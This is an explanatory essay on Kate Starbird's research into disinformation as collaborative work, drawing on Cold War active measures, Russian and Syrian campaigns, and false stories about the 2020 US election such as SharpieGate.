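# Kate Starbird's theory of disinformation as participatory and collaborative work

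## What Starbird means by disinformation, and what she argues against

Kate Starbird, a researcher of online rumours at the University of Washington, argues that disinformation campaigns work largely through ordinary people who join in, often sincerely. Automated accounts and paid impostors matter too, but they are only part of a campaign, because the crowd around them spreads and reworks their material and adds its own.

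Starbird set out her view in two publications in 2019. *Disinformation's spread*, a one-page comment in the journal *Nature* in July, presented it to a general scientific readership. In November, Starbird, Arif and Wilson (2019) made the longer academic case in *Disinformation as Collaborative Work*, drawing on three studies of online campaigns. They argued against an account that blamed bots, which are automated accounts, and trolls, which in this literature means people, often paid, who post under false identities. In that account, they wrote, manipulation is "something done to human crowds rather than something human crowds do".

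### The terms

The vocabulary is a mess, and Starbird says so. An invented case helps to keep the words apart.

Suppose a river floods a town, and a resident whose tap water has turned brown posts that the treatment plant must have failed. Her post is a rumour, an unverified story that people pass on while trying to understand an uncertain event. It may turn out to be true. In her public lecture *A Spotlight on Rumors*, Starbird (2025) described rumours as a natural product of people making sense of a crisis together, and not bad in themselves.

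Engineers then test the water and announce that it is safe and that the colour comes from harmless sediment. A neighbour who missed the announcement keeps telling people that the plant has failed. The neighbour's claim is misinformation, which is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone intends to deceive.

The same claim could also come from a consultant to the mayor's opponent. He has read the engineers' report but still posts that the plant has failed, next to a real photograph of the brown water, because the election is three weeks away. His sentence may match the neighbour's word for word, but it is disinformation, which is false or misleading content that someone deliberately seeds or spreads for a goal, usually a political one.

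Over the three weeks, he hires people to pose as worried parents, tips off a local reporter, and digs up an old, accurate story about the mayor's cuts to the water budget. He is now running a strategic information operation, an effort by a state or other group to change how people see events by deliberately altering the information around them. Disinformation is one kind of operation. If the mayor's office paid people to bury the complaints under cheerful posts about the flood volunteers, that would also be an operation, even if every post were true. Starbird and her co-authors give a real example, the Chinese practice of flooding online conversations with positive messages or changing the subject.

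Suppose the neighbour believes the consultant's posts and adds a photograph of her own brown bathwater. She is not lying, so anyone who classifies each post by its sender's intent will call hers misinformation. Much of Starbird's theory depends on judging disinformation at the level of the campaign instead, and at that level the photograph is part of it.

### From disaster volunteers to Russian trolls

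Before she studied disinformation, Starbird did her doctoral work in crisis informatics, the study of how people use information technology in disasters. Her dissertation was about volunteers who used Twitter and similar tools to help others find supplies or learn which roads had closed.

After the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, Starbird's team collected about ten million tweets and found several sorts of rumour in them. Mostly well-meaning people tried to identify the bombers and accused innocent men. Attention-seekers invented a little girl who had died running the race, and illustrated the story with a picture of a girl in a different race. Others claimed that Navy SEALs or other government agents had carried out the bombing. These last rumours seemed so marginal that the team almost left them out of its first paper. Starbird had expected to demonstrate a "self-correcting crowd"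 that finds and calls out falsehoods, but in more than a dozen studies between 2013 and 2016, her team found that crowds rarely did this.

In the Boston data, when tweets about other rumours linked to websites, the links usually led to articles debunking the claim. The conspiracy tweets linked to dozens or hundreds of sites that the researchers had mostly never heard of. When they followed such links in later events, they found a web of conspiracy sites, clickbait, hyper-partisan outlets and the state media of Russia and Iran. The lab did not yet have a good word for this. *Online Disinformation* (Zong, 2018), live notes on a talk Starbird gave at MIT, reports that her group at first took "disinformation" to mean intentional misinformation. They later took up the history of the Soviet term *dezinformatsiya*, and with it the idea that a campaign may aim to confuse people more than to convince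 them.

In autumn 2017 Starbird's group published a study of Twitter arguments about the Black Lives Matter movement. Within weeks the US House Intelligence Committee released a list of accounts that Twitter had tied to the Internet Research Agency, an organisation in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans online. Starbird recognised some of the names from her own paper.

Attention understandably settled on bots and trolls after that, because the operation involved a foreign government, a building and a list of accounts that the platforms could delete. Facebook built its policy around "coordinated inauthentic behavior", its term for accounts that work together while misrepresenting who they are. Starbird and her co-authors complained in 2019 that academic research, too, often concentrated on automated accounts and paid workers. In her 2025 lecture, Starbird called the foreign-troll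 story of 2016 "an easy one" that covered less than half of what had happened, and she included herself among the people who had told it.

Axios' *Human actors are changing the spread of disinformation* (2019), a report on a talk Starbird gave at Stanford, likened what came next to a switch from employees to volunteers. Her *Nature* comment traces the strategy back decades, to a man who had practised it, so the volunteers are not as new as that comparison suggests.

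### What she takes from Bittman

Ladislav Bittman joined the Czechoslovak intelligence service, the StB, in 1954. Ten years later he became deputy chief of its new department for "active measures", the Soviet bloc's name for covert political warfare. According to Radio Prague's *Famous Cold War spy Ladislav Bittman dies aged 87*, he turned himself in to the CIA a couple of weeks after the invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968. He later taught at Boston University under the name Lawrence Martin. In *Active Measures*, Rid (2020) calls him perhaps the most important Soviet-bloc defector to testify and write about disinformation.

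Bittman's best-known operation illustrates his ideas. Walton's *Cold War Disinformation* reconstructs it from the StB's archives and an interview with Bittman shortly before his death. In 1964 a Czech television crew planned to film two lakes near the West German border where people suspected the Nazis had hidden things. Before the crew arrived, Bittman's team sank four chests in one of them, the Black Lake. Bittman, a sports diver, then joined the crew, posing as a helpful official, and the crew found the chests. The authorities immediately impounded them, saying they might contain explosives. The chests actually held blank paper, because the StB was still looking for documents. It planned to mix forgeries with genuine German papers, but those from the Soviet Union arrived only on the eve of the September press conference where the interior minister announced the staged discovery. Czech,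 Soviet and then Western media reported it. The aim was to embarrass West Germany over its Nazi past.

One of three things Starbird borrows from Bittman's writings is the campaign as the unit of analysis. Bittman held that a single active measure would achieve little, but that years of them would add up. So Starbird and her co-authors treat disinformation as a collection of actions, and ask how the pieces fit together to serve a purpose before they ask whether any one piece is true.

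Another is the "rational core," the plausible or checkable material around which a campaign has to build its half-truths and exaggerations. The Black Lake campaign had a substantial core, because divers had just found real Nazi chests full of forged British banknotes in an Austrian lake, and the Czech crew came across real Nazi explosives in a lake next to the Black Lake.

An unwitting agent is someone who advances a campaign without knowing it. In Bittman's day this was usually a journalist. An operator would offer an anonymous tip that promised a scoop or fit what the reporter already believed, and the reporter would publish the story in good faith. The television crew played much the same role.

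Starbird's account differs somewhat from Bittman's, though. *Former Czech spy teaches ways to recognize disinformation*, a 1986 Christian Science Monitor interview, gives his definition of disinformation as the deliberate manipulation of a message that someone secretly introduces into an opponent's communication system. The film crew only passed on a find that the StB had staged, whereas Starbird's unwitting agents create part of the message themselves. Her comment describes real members of online communities "co-creating frames and narratives", where a frame is the interpretation through which people select evidence and give it meaning. Researchers can also see more of this than they could in the Cold War, because posts leave records and they don't have to rely on a defector's memory.

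Bittman also separated disinformation from propaganda, because the source of propaganda is easy to identify. By that test, much of what Starbird studied in the 2020 US election looks more like propaganda, since politicians and verified accounts spread claims under their own names. In *Crowdsourcing Reality*, a 2026 episode of the podcast News Over Noise, Starbird said that she increasingly thinks in terms of "participatory propaganda", because some of these campaigns are hard to classify as disinformation.

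### Four misconceptions

In her *Nature* comment, Starbird admits that she at first overlooked disinformation in her own data, hoping to get past it to something more important. She writes that the misconceptions that misled her were still hampering the response to disinformation.

According to Starbird, people most often go wrong by equating disinformation with falsehood. If they were right, a platform would only have to mark each post as true or false. But a campaign can put an accurate fact in a misleading context or attach the wrong caption to a real photograph. In the flooded town, a fact-checker would have to rate the story about the mayor's budget cuts as true.

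Starbird also argues against the view that disinformation comes mainly from trolls who write it and bots that promote it. She says effective campaigns involve many kinds of participant, and "might even include a majority of 'unwitting agents'" who amplify and embellish the message. Her claim about a majority is tentative, and she offers no count. One would be hard to make, since it would require knowing what thousands of strangers believed about their own posts. She does say without hedging that real community members contribute actively, which is all her larger argument requires.

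A subtler mistake is to infer a campaign's goal from its message. Starbird's lab had found campaigns promoting several views at once, often conflicting ones, which makes little sense if the goal is to persuade people of any of them. She grants that campaigns have specific tactical aims, such as discouraging African Americans from voting in 2016. Often, though, the particular message does not matter, and she and others fear the slow loss of the common ground that democracies need. She presents this as an opinion ("I and others think"). Bittman's recollections fit this view. He told Walton that the main, unwritten purpose of the Black Lake operation was to make a nuisance and create chaos, and that he had left this out of his reports because nobody could measure it.

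Starbird says the most dangerous misconception about disinformation is that it fools only other people, the uneducated or the naive. On many of the websites her team studied, readers are told to think critically and do their own research. Zong reports that Starbird, speaking at MIT, described an acquaintance who looked for information about genetically modified food, landed on the website of the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones, and came away believing that the earth is flat. Her own researchers were also susceptible. Starbird and colleagues write that when an operation amplified progressive messages some of them agreed with, they caught themselves doubting whether it was a problem, or even an operation.

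### The argument in premises

Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Disinformation is a campaign, and its purpose, more than the truth of any single post, makes it one.
2. Campaigns depend on people whom no organiser commands.
3. These people create content as well as passing it on.
4. Operators and crowds shape each other: operators imitate a community and steer it, and they also pick up what the community produces and send it back.

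Therefore nobody can understand, measure or counter a campaign by looking only at fake accounts.

The opening premise is a choice about how to define disinformation. Someone who defines it by each sender's intent excludes sincere participants from the start, and will then find that it comes mostly from bots and trolls. The other premises are claims about what happens online, so they need evidence, and they can be made in stronger or weaker forms. A campaign staffed entirely by paid impostors would still be disinformation, but Starbird's theory would have little to add about it. She leaves room for such cases in *Nature* by writing that *effective* campaigns draw in diverse participants. That claim depends on what counts as effective, which is still disputed.

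Starbird objects to models that take the number of troll posts as input and give likes, retweets or votes as output. In the flooded town, such a model would count the hired parents' posts but miss the bathwater photograph and whatever the neighbour's friends made of it. Countering disinformation is difficult for the same reason. If a platform deleted all of the consultant's fake parents, the neighbour would still be posting under her own name about her own tap. To stop her, the platform would have to act against a sincere person, and Starbird and colleagues accept that this could conflict with free speech and with the platform's role as a place for activists to organise.

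## Collaborative work: orchestrated, cultivated and emergent operations

Starbird, Arif and Wilson wrote their 2019 paper for researchers in computer-supported cooperative work, the study of how people use computers to do things together. The field distinguishes "big W" work, which people do inside formal organisations, from "little w" work, which a scattered crowd divides among its members, as Starbird's disaster volunteers did. A disinformation campaign can contain both. In the flooded town, the hired parents had jobs, while the neighbour with the bathwater photograph joined in voluntarily. Starbird and her colleagues wanted to explain how paid staff and volunteers end up contributing to the same campaign, often without knowing about each other.

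In their explanation, the platform's features, the ties and norms of the people on it, and what each person does keep changing one another. Suppose a woman follows an activist on Twitter, so that his posts appear in her feed. She likes one, and the algorithm shows her more like it. She notices that the people she now reads put a certain hashtag in their profiles, so she adds it to hers, and newcomers copy her. An operator who joins such a group can therefore shift what it regards as normal as well as spread a message.

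To study this, the team moves back and forth between large-scale patterns and individual posts. It collects tweets on a subject and draws a network graph in which each dot is an account, and accounts sit closer together if one has retweeted (forwarded) the other. The researchers then read the tweets and profiles in the clusters that form, to find out who these people are and what they are doing. They draw new graphs to explore questions that come up in the reading. They also have to judge from reading an account whether it belongs to a sincere activist, because the graph only shows who retweeted whom.

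They applied the method to three cases, each of which they had studied for a year or more. All three had ties to the Russian government's information apparatus.

### Orchestrated: the Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency is a clear example of big-W work. Lyudmila Savchuk, an activist who worked undercover in its St Petersburg building, told journalists that supervisors handed out lists of topics and staff posted about them from troll accounts throughout their shifts. Staff had some freedom, since they invented their own personas and improvised the posts.

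In *Acting the Part*, Arif, Stewart and Starbird (2018) examined the agency's role in the Black Lives Matter argument on Twitter. The lab already had tweets about the movement and about shootings in 2016, and a graph of them split into one cluster that supported the movement and one that opposed it. The researchers found accounts from the congressional list in both clusters. They then studied the accounts' activity preserved by the Internet Archive, and later the full set of the agency's tweets, which Twitter released.

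The agency ran more than 3,000 accounts, about half of them in English. Some posed as local news outlets and reposted real headlines. Others played hashtag games to gain followers. The most successful posed as politically active Americans, either African Americans and Black Lives Matter activists or white conservatives, mostly from southern states. These roughly 300 accounts wrote about a third of the agency's English-language tweets but drew 85% of its English-language retweets, some 18.5 million. They got roughly eleven times as many retweets per tweet as the agency's other English-language accounts. This suggests that the agency got its reach by posing as members of a community, though retweets don't measure persuasion.

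Those communities already existed. The agency first tweeted about Black Lives Matter roughly 18 months after the movement began, and Starbird and colleagues stress that the movement was an "unwitting host" and not a Russian product.

On the right, the agency's accounts joined activity that was partly organised by the Patriotic Journalist Network, a domestic group active since at least 2014. The network gave its members online tools for tweeting conservative messages together, sometimes automatically. The agency's accounts tweeted the group's hashtag more than 10,000 times, mostly by retweeting real members. They retweeted one influential member more than 1,140 times, and that person followed at least seven of the agency's accounts. In rare cases, agency staff worked directly with American activists, for example to organise street protests.

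### Cultivated: the campaign against the White Helmets

The White Helmets were volunteers who rescued people in rebel-held parts of Syria after air strikes, mostly by the Syrian government and its Russian allies. They also filmed what they saw, and the films won sympathy abroad. Their opponents called them terrorists and accused them of staging chemical attacks.

Starbird's team began collecting tweets that mentioned the group in June 2017. Critical accounts outnumbered supportive ones by about 40% and produced about three times as much content, so the average critic posted roughly twice as much as the average supporter. The core accounts were not bots, and most seemed to belong to sincere activists rather than paid trolls. Many of these activists had come from anti-war or pro-Palestinian causes. A few prominent accounts appeared to be run by agents of governments or of groups such as Hezbollah,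 though the team found it very hard to tell these agents from the real activists.

One routine recurred often enough for the authors to write out a template of it:

1. An activist finds a tweet that praises the White Helmets.
2. She quotes it in a tweet of her own, with a remark to the effect that they are "at it again", and puts the names of seven or so allies at the front.
3. Some of the allies retweet her, while others reply to the original author with objections.
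4. The author, suddenly facing a crowd of hostile strangers, may think twice before praising the White Helmets again.

The activist never asks anyone to attack. Regulars know what to do and newcomers can learn by watching, so the group coordinates without anyone directing it. In the template, the allies are activists, journalists and one "agent", so a single tweet can mobilize both sincere people and a state's representative.

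*Assembling Strategic Narratives* (Wilson, Zhou and Starbird, 2018) looks more closely at one episode, the dispute over a boy from Aleppo named Omran Daqneesh. In August 2016 a photograph of him sitting in an ambulance circulated worldwide. The White Helmets had pulled him from the rubble after an air strike reportedly destroyed his home. In June 2017 he and his father reappeared in media loyal to President Assad, and the father disputed the story. The researchers collected 2,966 English-language tweets about Omran and 21,940 retweets over 20 days. The main pro-government cluster contained more than half of the 17,284 accounts and produced 63% of the material, while an opposing cluster of activists produced about 6%. CNN tweeted about him once, received many hostile replies and answered none of them. Pro-government accounts repeatedly promised "the truth" about Omran but never agreed on one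 version. One tweet called him a child actor, and others called him a victim of propaganda by NATO or by ISIS.

Outside Twitter, the campaign spread through websites that copied articles. In *Ecosystem or Echo-System?*, Starbird, Arif and colleagues (2018) traced how websites linked in tweets about the White Helmets shared content. A small number of outlets wrote most of the original articles against the group. Some were state media, such as the Russian broadcaster RT, and others called themselves independent but consistently matched Russian or Iranian positions. A larger number of sites republished these articles, often word for word. These sites had names like TruePatriot and ActivistPost and appealed to readers with quite different politics. A careful reader who checked a claim on three of them might mistake copies of the same article for independent confirmation.

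Starbird and colleagues attribute the copying to a mixture of sharing agreements, opportunism and software that makes republishing easy, so it does not prove that anyone directed it. They also found little evidence of top-down orchestration on Twitter. But they did see states helping people who were useful to them. RT interviewed friendly Western writers, which raised their standing and brought them more readers. They therefore call the operation "cultivated". They have thinner evidence for their claim that it largely worked. They saw material critical of the White Helmets crowding the group out on Twitter and YouTube and in search results, but they did not measure what readers came to believe.

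### Emergent: conspiracy theories about shootings

After a mass shooting, some people online conclude that the official story is a lie. They may call the event a "hoax", meaning that it did not happen and actors played the victims, or a "false flag", meaning that it did happen but hidden plotters framed the wrong person. Starbird's team collected tweets containing words such as "shooter" and "gunman" from January to October 2016. The team then drew a graph of the websites that the conspiracy tweets cited, connecting two sites whenever the same user had linked to both, and recorded whether each site promoted the theories, disputed them or simply reported the shooting.

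After the attack on the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, several accounts argued, without anyone directing them, about whether it was a hoax or a false flag. They settled on false flag because it fitted the emerging evidence better. The discussion was reasonable in a way, but its participants had ruled out the ordinary explanation before it began, as they did after every shooting.

The websites joined these episodes after they had started. Their writers combined the crowd's evidence into a single story, which readers posted back to Twitter and which stayed online after people had stopped seeing the tweets. Most of the sites that promoted the shooting theories also carried dozens of articles on other conspiracy theories, from vaccines to the flat earth, and many consistently supported Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin. This may have been strategic, but the authors note that sites with small budgets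 may simply fill their pages with free content.

An operation requires somebody who deliberately manipulates what others see, but most of the people spreading these theories appeared to be true believers. Starbird and her co-authors still consider it an operation because outside interests were involved. RT, Sputnik and Iran's PressTV were among the sites that contributed to the theories. They also argue that older campaigns helped shape the crowd's habits of thought over decades, citing Soviet efforts to spread the stories that the CIA killed President Kennedy and that American scientists created AIDS.

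Only the point about state media rests on the team's own data, and even a link to RT does not show what RT's editors intended. The point about older campaigns is historically plausible, but nine months of tweets cannot test it. Starbird's team ends up calling the case "a largely emergent and self-sustaining activity" that operations have shaped. That description is more defensible than "operation", because states made use of this crowd but it would probably have gone on theorising without them.

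### How well the three labels hold up

Starbird and her co-authors say that all three dynamics appear in every case, and they do not offer the labels as a strict classification. The labels are best read as identifying the dominant dynamic in each case. The Internet Research Agency, for example, was an orchestrated organisation, but it cultivated communities that had emerged without it. The campaign against the White Helmets had orchestrated parts, such as RT's programming.

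These labels also depend on what the researchers know. Activists may have coordinated in private messages, and some who looked sincere may have been paid. Starbird and colleagues think such hidden coordination is possible and even likely in the Syrian case, and Wilson and colleagues could not rule it out in the argument over Omran. The lab has missed hidden coordination before, when its first Black Lives Matter paper presented several of the agency's accounts as ordinary participants. A leaked list or a defector can establish that a campaign was orchestrated, but researchers cannot rule out orchestration from tweets alone, however many they collect. The labels "cultivated" and "emergent" are therefore more provisional than "orchestrated".

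All three cases involve Russia, so the pattern might be specific to that country, but the paper also gives two examples from elsewhere. One is "the Ring", a network of neighbourhood volunteers in Nazi Germany who adapted national propaganda to local conditions. The historian Randall Bytwerk, whom the paper quotes, explains that everyone knew party members had to say the right things, so a shopkeeper or a teacher with no obvious tie to the party was more convincing. The Ring shows that recruiting ordinary people is an old idea, but because it was an organised network, it is a better precedent for cultivated operations than for emergent ones.

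The other example comes from Jonathan Ong and Jason Cabañes, who studied political campaigning in the Philippines. They found public relations professionals running hierarchies of paid influencers and fake accounts, with very little automation, for parties across the political spectrum. Starbird and her co-authors see a hint in this study that operators there also picked up messages from the crowd and sent them back. Wilson and colleagues contrast the same study with Syria, since most of the Filipino workers probably knew they belonged to a network. The two readings are compatible, but the second limits what researchers can learn from the Philippines about unwitting participants. A more recent Philippine case is closer to Starbird's idea of a host community. In June 2026 DFRLab, a research group that investigates influence operations, reported that a domestic network was attacking the Facebook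 pages of Filipino activists to discredit them, while a Chinese network exploited the same pages to attack the government.

### The trouble with "coordinated inauthentic behaviour"

Facebook's main rule against manipulation campaigns concerned deception about identity. Nathaniel Gleicher, then the company's head of cybersecurity policy, explained the reasoning in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019). He wrote that most of what these campaigns post is not provably false and would be "acceptable political discourse if shared by authentic audiences". In domestic campaigns built around fake accounts, Facebook would also remove real accounts that were directly involved, but it deliberately left alone sincere people who merely agreed with a campaign.

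Starbird and colleagues argue that such a rule becomes less effective as a campaign matures. Once a story has caught on, real people spread it under their own names and often come to see doing so as part of their identity. They suggest that platforms might instead judge a whole campaign by its strategic intent and act on material based on its origin, regardless of who shares it.

In the Syrian case, this would mean restricting an article that an anti-war activist believes and has every right to post. Starbird and her co-authors concede that this would limit free speech, and add that a neutral procedure cannot solve the problem because any workable policy has to take a position on values. Their proposal also requires someone at the platform to decide what a campaign is for, a difficulty they do not discuss. In the shooting theories, there may be no organiser whose intent could settle the matter.

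Facebook later partly closed the gap. According to Inquirer Technology's *FB cracks down on harmful real networks, using playbook against fakes*, a leaked internal report on the "Stop the Steal" movement of 2020 and 2021 found that the company had "little policy around coordinated authentic harm". In September 2021, Facebook announced measures against "coordinated social harm" by groups of mostly real users, and applied them to a network linked to Querdenken, a German movement against COVID restrictions (Gleicher, *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks*, 2021). These measures cover only tightly organised groups that repeatedly break Facebook's content rules, such as those against incitement or harmful health misinformation. They might have covered activists who hounded supporters of the White Helmets, but probably not people who only shared the articles.

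In late 2026, Meta's rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour still depended on identity. Its current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, applies to sophisticated operations in which "false identities are central" and whose operators try to evade detection or appear authentic. Meta has dropped an earlier requirement that they also "primarily seek to manipulate public debate". The policy now states that when operators co-opt or target a real community, Meta may remove the operators and let uninvolved people stay. That would have been about the right outcome for Black Lives Matter in 2016. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) repeats that the company acts on behaviour, not content.

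Even so, the rule covers some unwitting agents. Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes two campaigns in Africa, probably run for Russian clients, that relied on local freelancers who managed social media for a living and often used their own accounts. In the larger campaign, Meta removed 67 accounts and 70 pages, which about 621,400 accounts followed. Meta believed that most of the freelancers did not know who was ultimately paying them, but it removed them because they had disguised political advertisements and used fake accounts to return after earlier removals. An anti-war activist who reposts RT's articles unpaid, under her own name and from her only account, does neither of these things.

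## Top-down and bottom-up: how elites and audiences produce a false story together

The campaigns that Starbird and her co-authors described in 2019 all had some tie to Russia. But in 2020, most of the false claims of fraud in the US presidential election came from Americans, many of them posting under their own names. With no foreign agency to blame, researchers disagreed about how much of the story the public had contributed and how much it had heard from politicians and broadcasters.

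Benkler, Tilton and colleagues (2020), in *Mail-In Voter Fraud*, attributed the false story mainly to politicians and broadcasters, and gave social media a secondary role. They collected 55,000 online news stories, five million tweets and 75,000 public Facebook posts from March to August 2020 that connected postal voting with fraud, then looked for what had set off each jump in attention. President Trump had triggered all but one of the major peaks with a tweet, a press briefing or a television interview, and his party and campaign staff often repeated the message at the same time. The researchers found no peak that an online campaign had driven without an obvious prompt from elites. They also blamed reporters' habits of treating whatever a president says as news and presenting a disputed claim as one of two sides.

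In 2023 Starbird and two researchers at Stanford found that false stories moved both from elites to audiences and from audiences to elites. They used more than a billion tweets about voting, gathered from August 2020 to January 2021 with help from a coalition called the Election Integrity Partnership. From hundreds of false or misleading claims, they chose three that came from different stages of the election, had each drawn more than 25,000 tweets, and were already familiar to the team. They then traced who started each story, who changed it and who made it popular.

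The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Benkler and colleagues measured when people paid attention to a topic, while Starbird's team followed particular stories, mostly from a later period. Trump could put fraud on the agenda whenever he liked, but he needed other people to discover that a pen had bled through a ballot in Arizona. Starbird's team also agrees that elites helped to seed all three stories. But its cases cannot show how often material from audiences spreads, or whether the campaign would have succeeded without it, because the team picked stories that had already spread widely.

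### SharpieGate

On election day, 3 November 2020, some polling places gave voters Sharpies, a brand of felt-tip pen. Officials in Arizona recommended them because the ink dries quickly and does not smear the scanners. The ink soaked through the paper, but this rarely caused a machine to reject a ballot, and officials could count rejected ballots in other ways.

The first worries came from Chicago, where a voter with few followers tweeted at 6:31 in the morning that the machine had trouble with his ballot. Nobody responded. Half an hour later, a conservative media personality in Chicago with 22,500 followers told people to bring their own pens. Her tweets and retweets of them made up 46% of that day's Twitter traffic about Sharpies. In Arizona, a voter with about 3,000 followers posted a photograph of a ballot marked for Trump and asked, "Electioneering?" It got 19 retweets. Some users tagged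 prominent Trump supporters to try to move a claim to better-known accounts, a tactic called trading up.

That night, an activist posted a Facebook video in which a woman said that officials were forcing people to use Sharpies and that this was invalidating votes. Fox News then called Arizona for Joe Biden. Talk on Twitter had died down when the polls closed, but within an hour or two of the call it picked up again, this time as an accusation. A conservative activist with 41,500 followers wrote that poll workers had known the machines would not read the pens, and added "FRAUD IN ARIZONA". Another account posted the video and said that Trump votes were being thrown out.

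An Arizona woman with fewer than 500 followers shared that second post, added that the state had a massive fraud problem, tagged the White House press secretary and begged somebody to listen. Other users retweeted her nearly 9,000 times. Her tweet was one of five that accounted for half of the story's growth during this stage, and three of the five came from accounts with few followers. Hours later she read a correction on a local news site and deleted her tweet. By then Charlie Kirk, the founder of the conservative group Turning Point USA, had retweeted her to his 1.8 million followers.

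The next morning Matt Schlapp, a veteran Republican operative, tweeted that Sharpies were "apparently" invalidating ballots in Republican precincts. Trump's two adult sons and several conservative media figures shared the claim. Between 10:00 and 11:30 Arizona time the story drew more than 80,000 tweets, more than in the previous 24 hours. News organisations then published corrections. Few people retweeted these, but tweets about the story declined as they appeared. A day later the Fox News host Maria Bartiromo, with 850,000 followers, revived the story by listing it alongside three other supposed irregularities. Her tweet set off about 25,000 more in an hour, and SharpieGate became part of a broader claim that Democrats had stolen the election.

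Prochaska, Duskin, Starbird and colleagues measured the change of tone in *Mobilizing Manufactured Reality* (2023) by reading samples of the tweets. Among 37 early tweets, 15 were honest attempts to work out what was happening and six alleged fraud outright. Among 78 of the most retweeted, three were honest attempts and 26 alleged fraud. The samples are small, and they cannot show whether influencers changed what people thought or accusations spread further than questions.

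### Two contrasting cases

SharpieGate has the clearest bottom-up beginning of the three. The Sonoma Ballots story, from late September, was much closer to the top-down pattern Benkler and colleagues described, except that the people at the top were partisan online journalists. Elijah Schaffer, a journalist with 245,000 followers, posted photographs of what he said were more than 1,000 postal ballots in a California dumpster. They were empty envelopes from the 2018 election, which the county was legally discarding. About five hours later the Gateway Pundit, a right-wing website, published the same photographs. Three-quarters of the roughly 45,000 tweets about the story retweeted Schaffer or linked to the website's article. The audience still had a part, because an unnamed reader had supplied the photographs.

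According to Prochaska and colleagues, Schaffer seemed to doubt the pictures within half an hour, once he realised that California had not yet sent out its ballots. But he did not withdraw the claim. He wrote that this sort of thing seemed to happen often, so the general suspicion remained even though the pictures no longer supported it.

In the third case, MaidenGate, 70% of the tweets came from or responded to one rising influencer, whom the researchers call L. She had 345 followers when the pandemic began and 86,000 by 10 November, when she claimed that someone had stolen her mother's vote in Michigan. She asked followers to check whether they were still registered under a former name, then retweeted those who said they were. A Republican congressman and Kirk took up her claim, and an organiser of the "Stop the Steal" movement spoke with her and presented her accusations on a livestream.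 His team created a shared document explaining how to file complaints. L gained nearly 30,000 followers in about 13 hours before Twitter suspended her. Nobody produced evidence that anyone had cast a vote in her mother's former name. L is hard to classify as elite or audience because she began the week as a fan retweeting famous conservatives, and they briefly retweeted her.

### The cycle, and why Starbird calls it improvisation

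Starbird's team found roughly the same sequence behind these stories:

1. Elites set an expectation. Trump said for months that Democrats would rig the election, and his campaign recruited an "Army for Trump" with instructions for watching the polls and online forms for reporting problems.
2. Audiences look for evidence. Some people make it up, but many misread something that they have really seen.
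3. Influencers select from this material and frame it, often with a hedge such as "Big if true" that protects them if the claim fails.
4. Elites amplify the result as proof of what they had predicted.
5. Participants gain attention, followers and a sense of belonging, which encourages them to look for more.

Nobody needs to direct these steps. The researchers compare them to improvisation, where performers such as jazz musicians share a goal and loose rules but have no script. Here the goal was to show that fraud had occurred, and people learned the rules by watching: find a problem with voting, collect similar reports, get an influencer's attention, and urge witnesses to sign statements for the lawyers. By MaidenGate, the participants had practiced for a week and could use Stop the Steal's contacts and websites.

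The comparison explains how thousands of strangers could work on one story without a plan. But it makes the participants sound more equal than they were. Schlapp's one hedged sentence reached far more people than the Arizona voters could have reached on their own, and any of the influencers could have ignored the story about the pens.

### Faulty frames

SharpieGate is awkward for fact-checkers because its central observation was true. In her 2025 lecture, Starbird used it to argue that "faulty frames" mislead people, as bad facts do. A messy pen looks like a means of theft to a voter who expects the election to be stolen, but not to one who expects an ordinary election.

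In conservative Antrim County, Michigan, a clerk's mistake with the voting software briefly gave Biden an unlikely lead before officials corrected it. Prochaska and colleagues found an accurate, fairly neutral tweet about the mistake from a conservative news outlet. Nine tweets in their sample quoted it, and the people who wrote them all had the correct facts but wrongly treated the mistake as evidence of fraud.

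This is one reason corrections did so little on election day. Officials in Arizona's Maricopa County explained by early afternoon that bleed-through would not affect the count, because the two sides of the ballot did not line up. The explanation answered the question about the pens, but a voter who already suspected the officials had no particular reason to believe them.

However, frames are harder to judge than facts. The frame "Democrats rigged the election" is also a claim that courts and auditors can test. "Immigration is ruining our towns" mixes checkable claims with a view about what matters, and a person who calls it faulty may simply disagree with that view. Starbird's argument is strongest where a frame makes a definite prediction, as the fraud frame did.

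### From a shared story to a protest

Prochaska and colleagues also asked how such stories get people to act. They borrow the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's idea of a "deep story", an underlying account of the world that feels true to a group and that its members can invoke without telling it. In 2020 the deep story was that a corrupt establishment was cheating conservatives. They argue that tweets first identified villains and built up a sense of injury, and that once enough people shared that feeling, organisers could ask them to take a specific action.

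The Sonoma sample, from five weeks before the vote, contained no specific calls to act. In SharpieGate, 12% to 24% of the tweets in each sample contained one. Nearly 30,000 tweets gave the phone number of a law firm that was collecting voters' accounts and later filed one of several lawsuits over the Arizona vote. Schlapp told Arizonans to look up their ballots on a state website. The site only tracked postal ballots, so people who had requested one and then voted in person saw the word "canceled" and thought their vote had not counted.

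The rumour also led to protests, which supplied new material for it. On 4 November a local group called AZ Patriots led a crowd to the county election office, where protesters pressed an employee to say something about Sharpies and filmed the answer. Other users then circulated the clip as an admission.

The study documents the calls to act and the events that followed, but it did not involve asking protesters why they came. Its Twitter data also end on 15 December, four days before Trump invited supporters to Washington for 6 January.

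### Right-wing media as improvised theatre

After the 2024 election, Starbird and Danielle Lee Tomson, the research manager of her centre, extended the idea from a campaign to a whole media system. In *What Improv Theatre Can Teach Us About Right-Wing Media*, Tomson and Starbird (2025) describe influencers as performers who look to the audience for a "game", an odd or novel idea to build a scene around, and then raise the stakes. Spectators cheer and heckle, and a few get called up on stage. The comparison draws on work by the researcher Anna Beers, who mapped a "theatre of influencers" by looking at which of them shared an audience. Fans of one tended to be fans of the others.

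The main example is the claim that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets. Republican politicians had spent months linking immigrants to crime and illegal voting. In late summer, a Facebook user in Ohio shared a suspicion that immigrants had eaten a neighbour's missing cat. Starbird thinks the suspicion probably began when someone saw a chicken on a barbecue. A local neo-Nazi leader brought it up at a public meeting, and a recording circulated on the fringe platforms Telegram and Gab, where influencers found it and added an unrelated photograph of a man carrying a bird. Trump's supporters used AI to make pictures of him rescuing animals, and members of Congress shared them. Trump then repeated the claim in his September debate with Kamala Harris, and users set his words to music.

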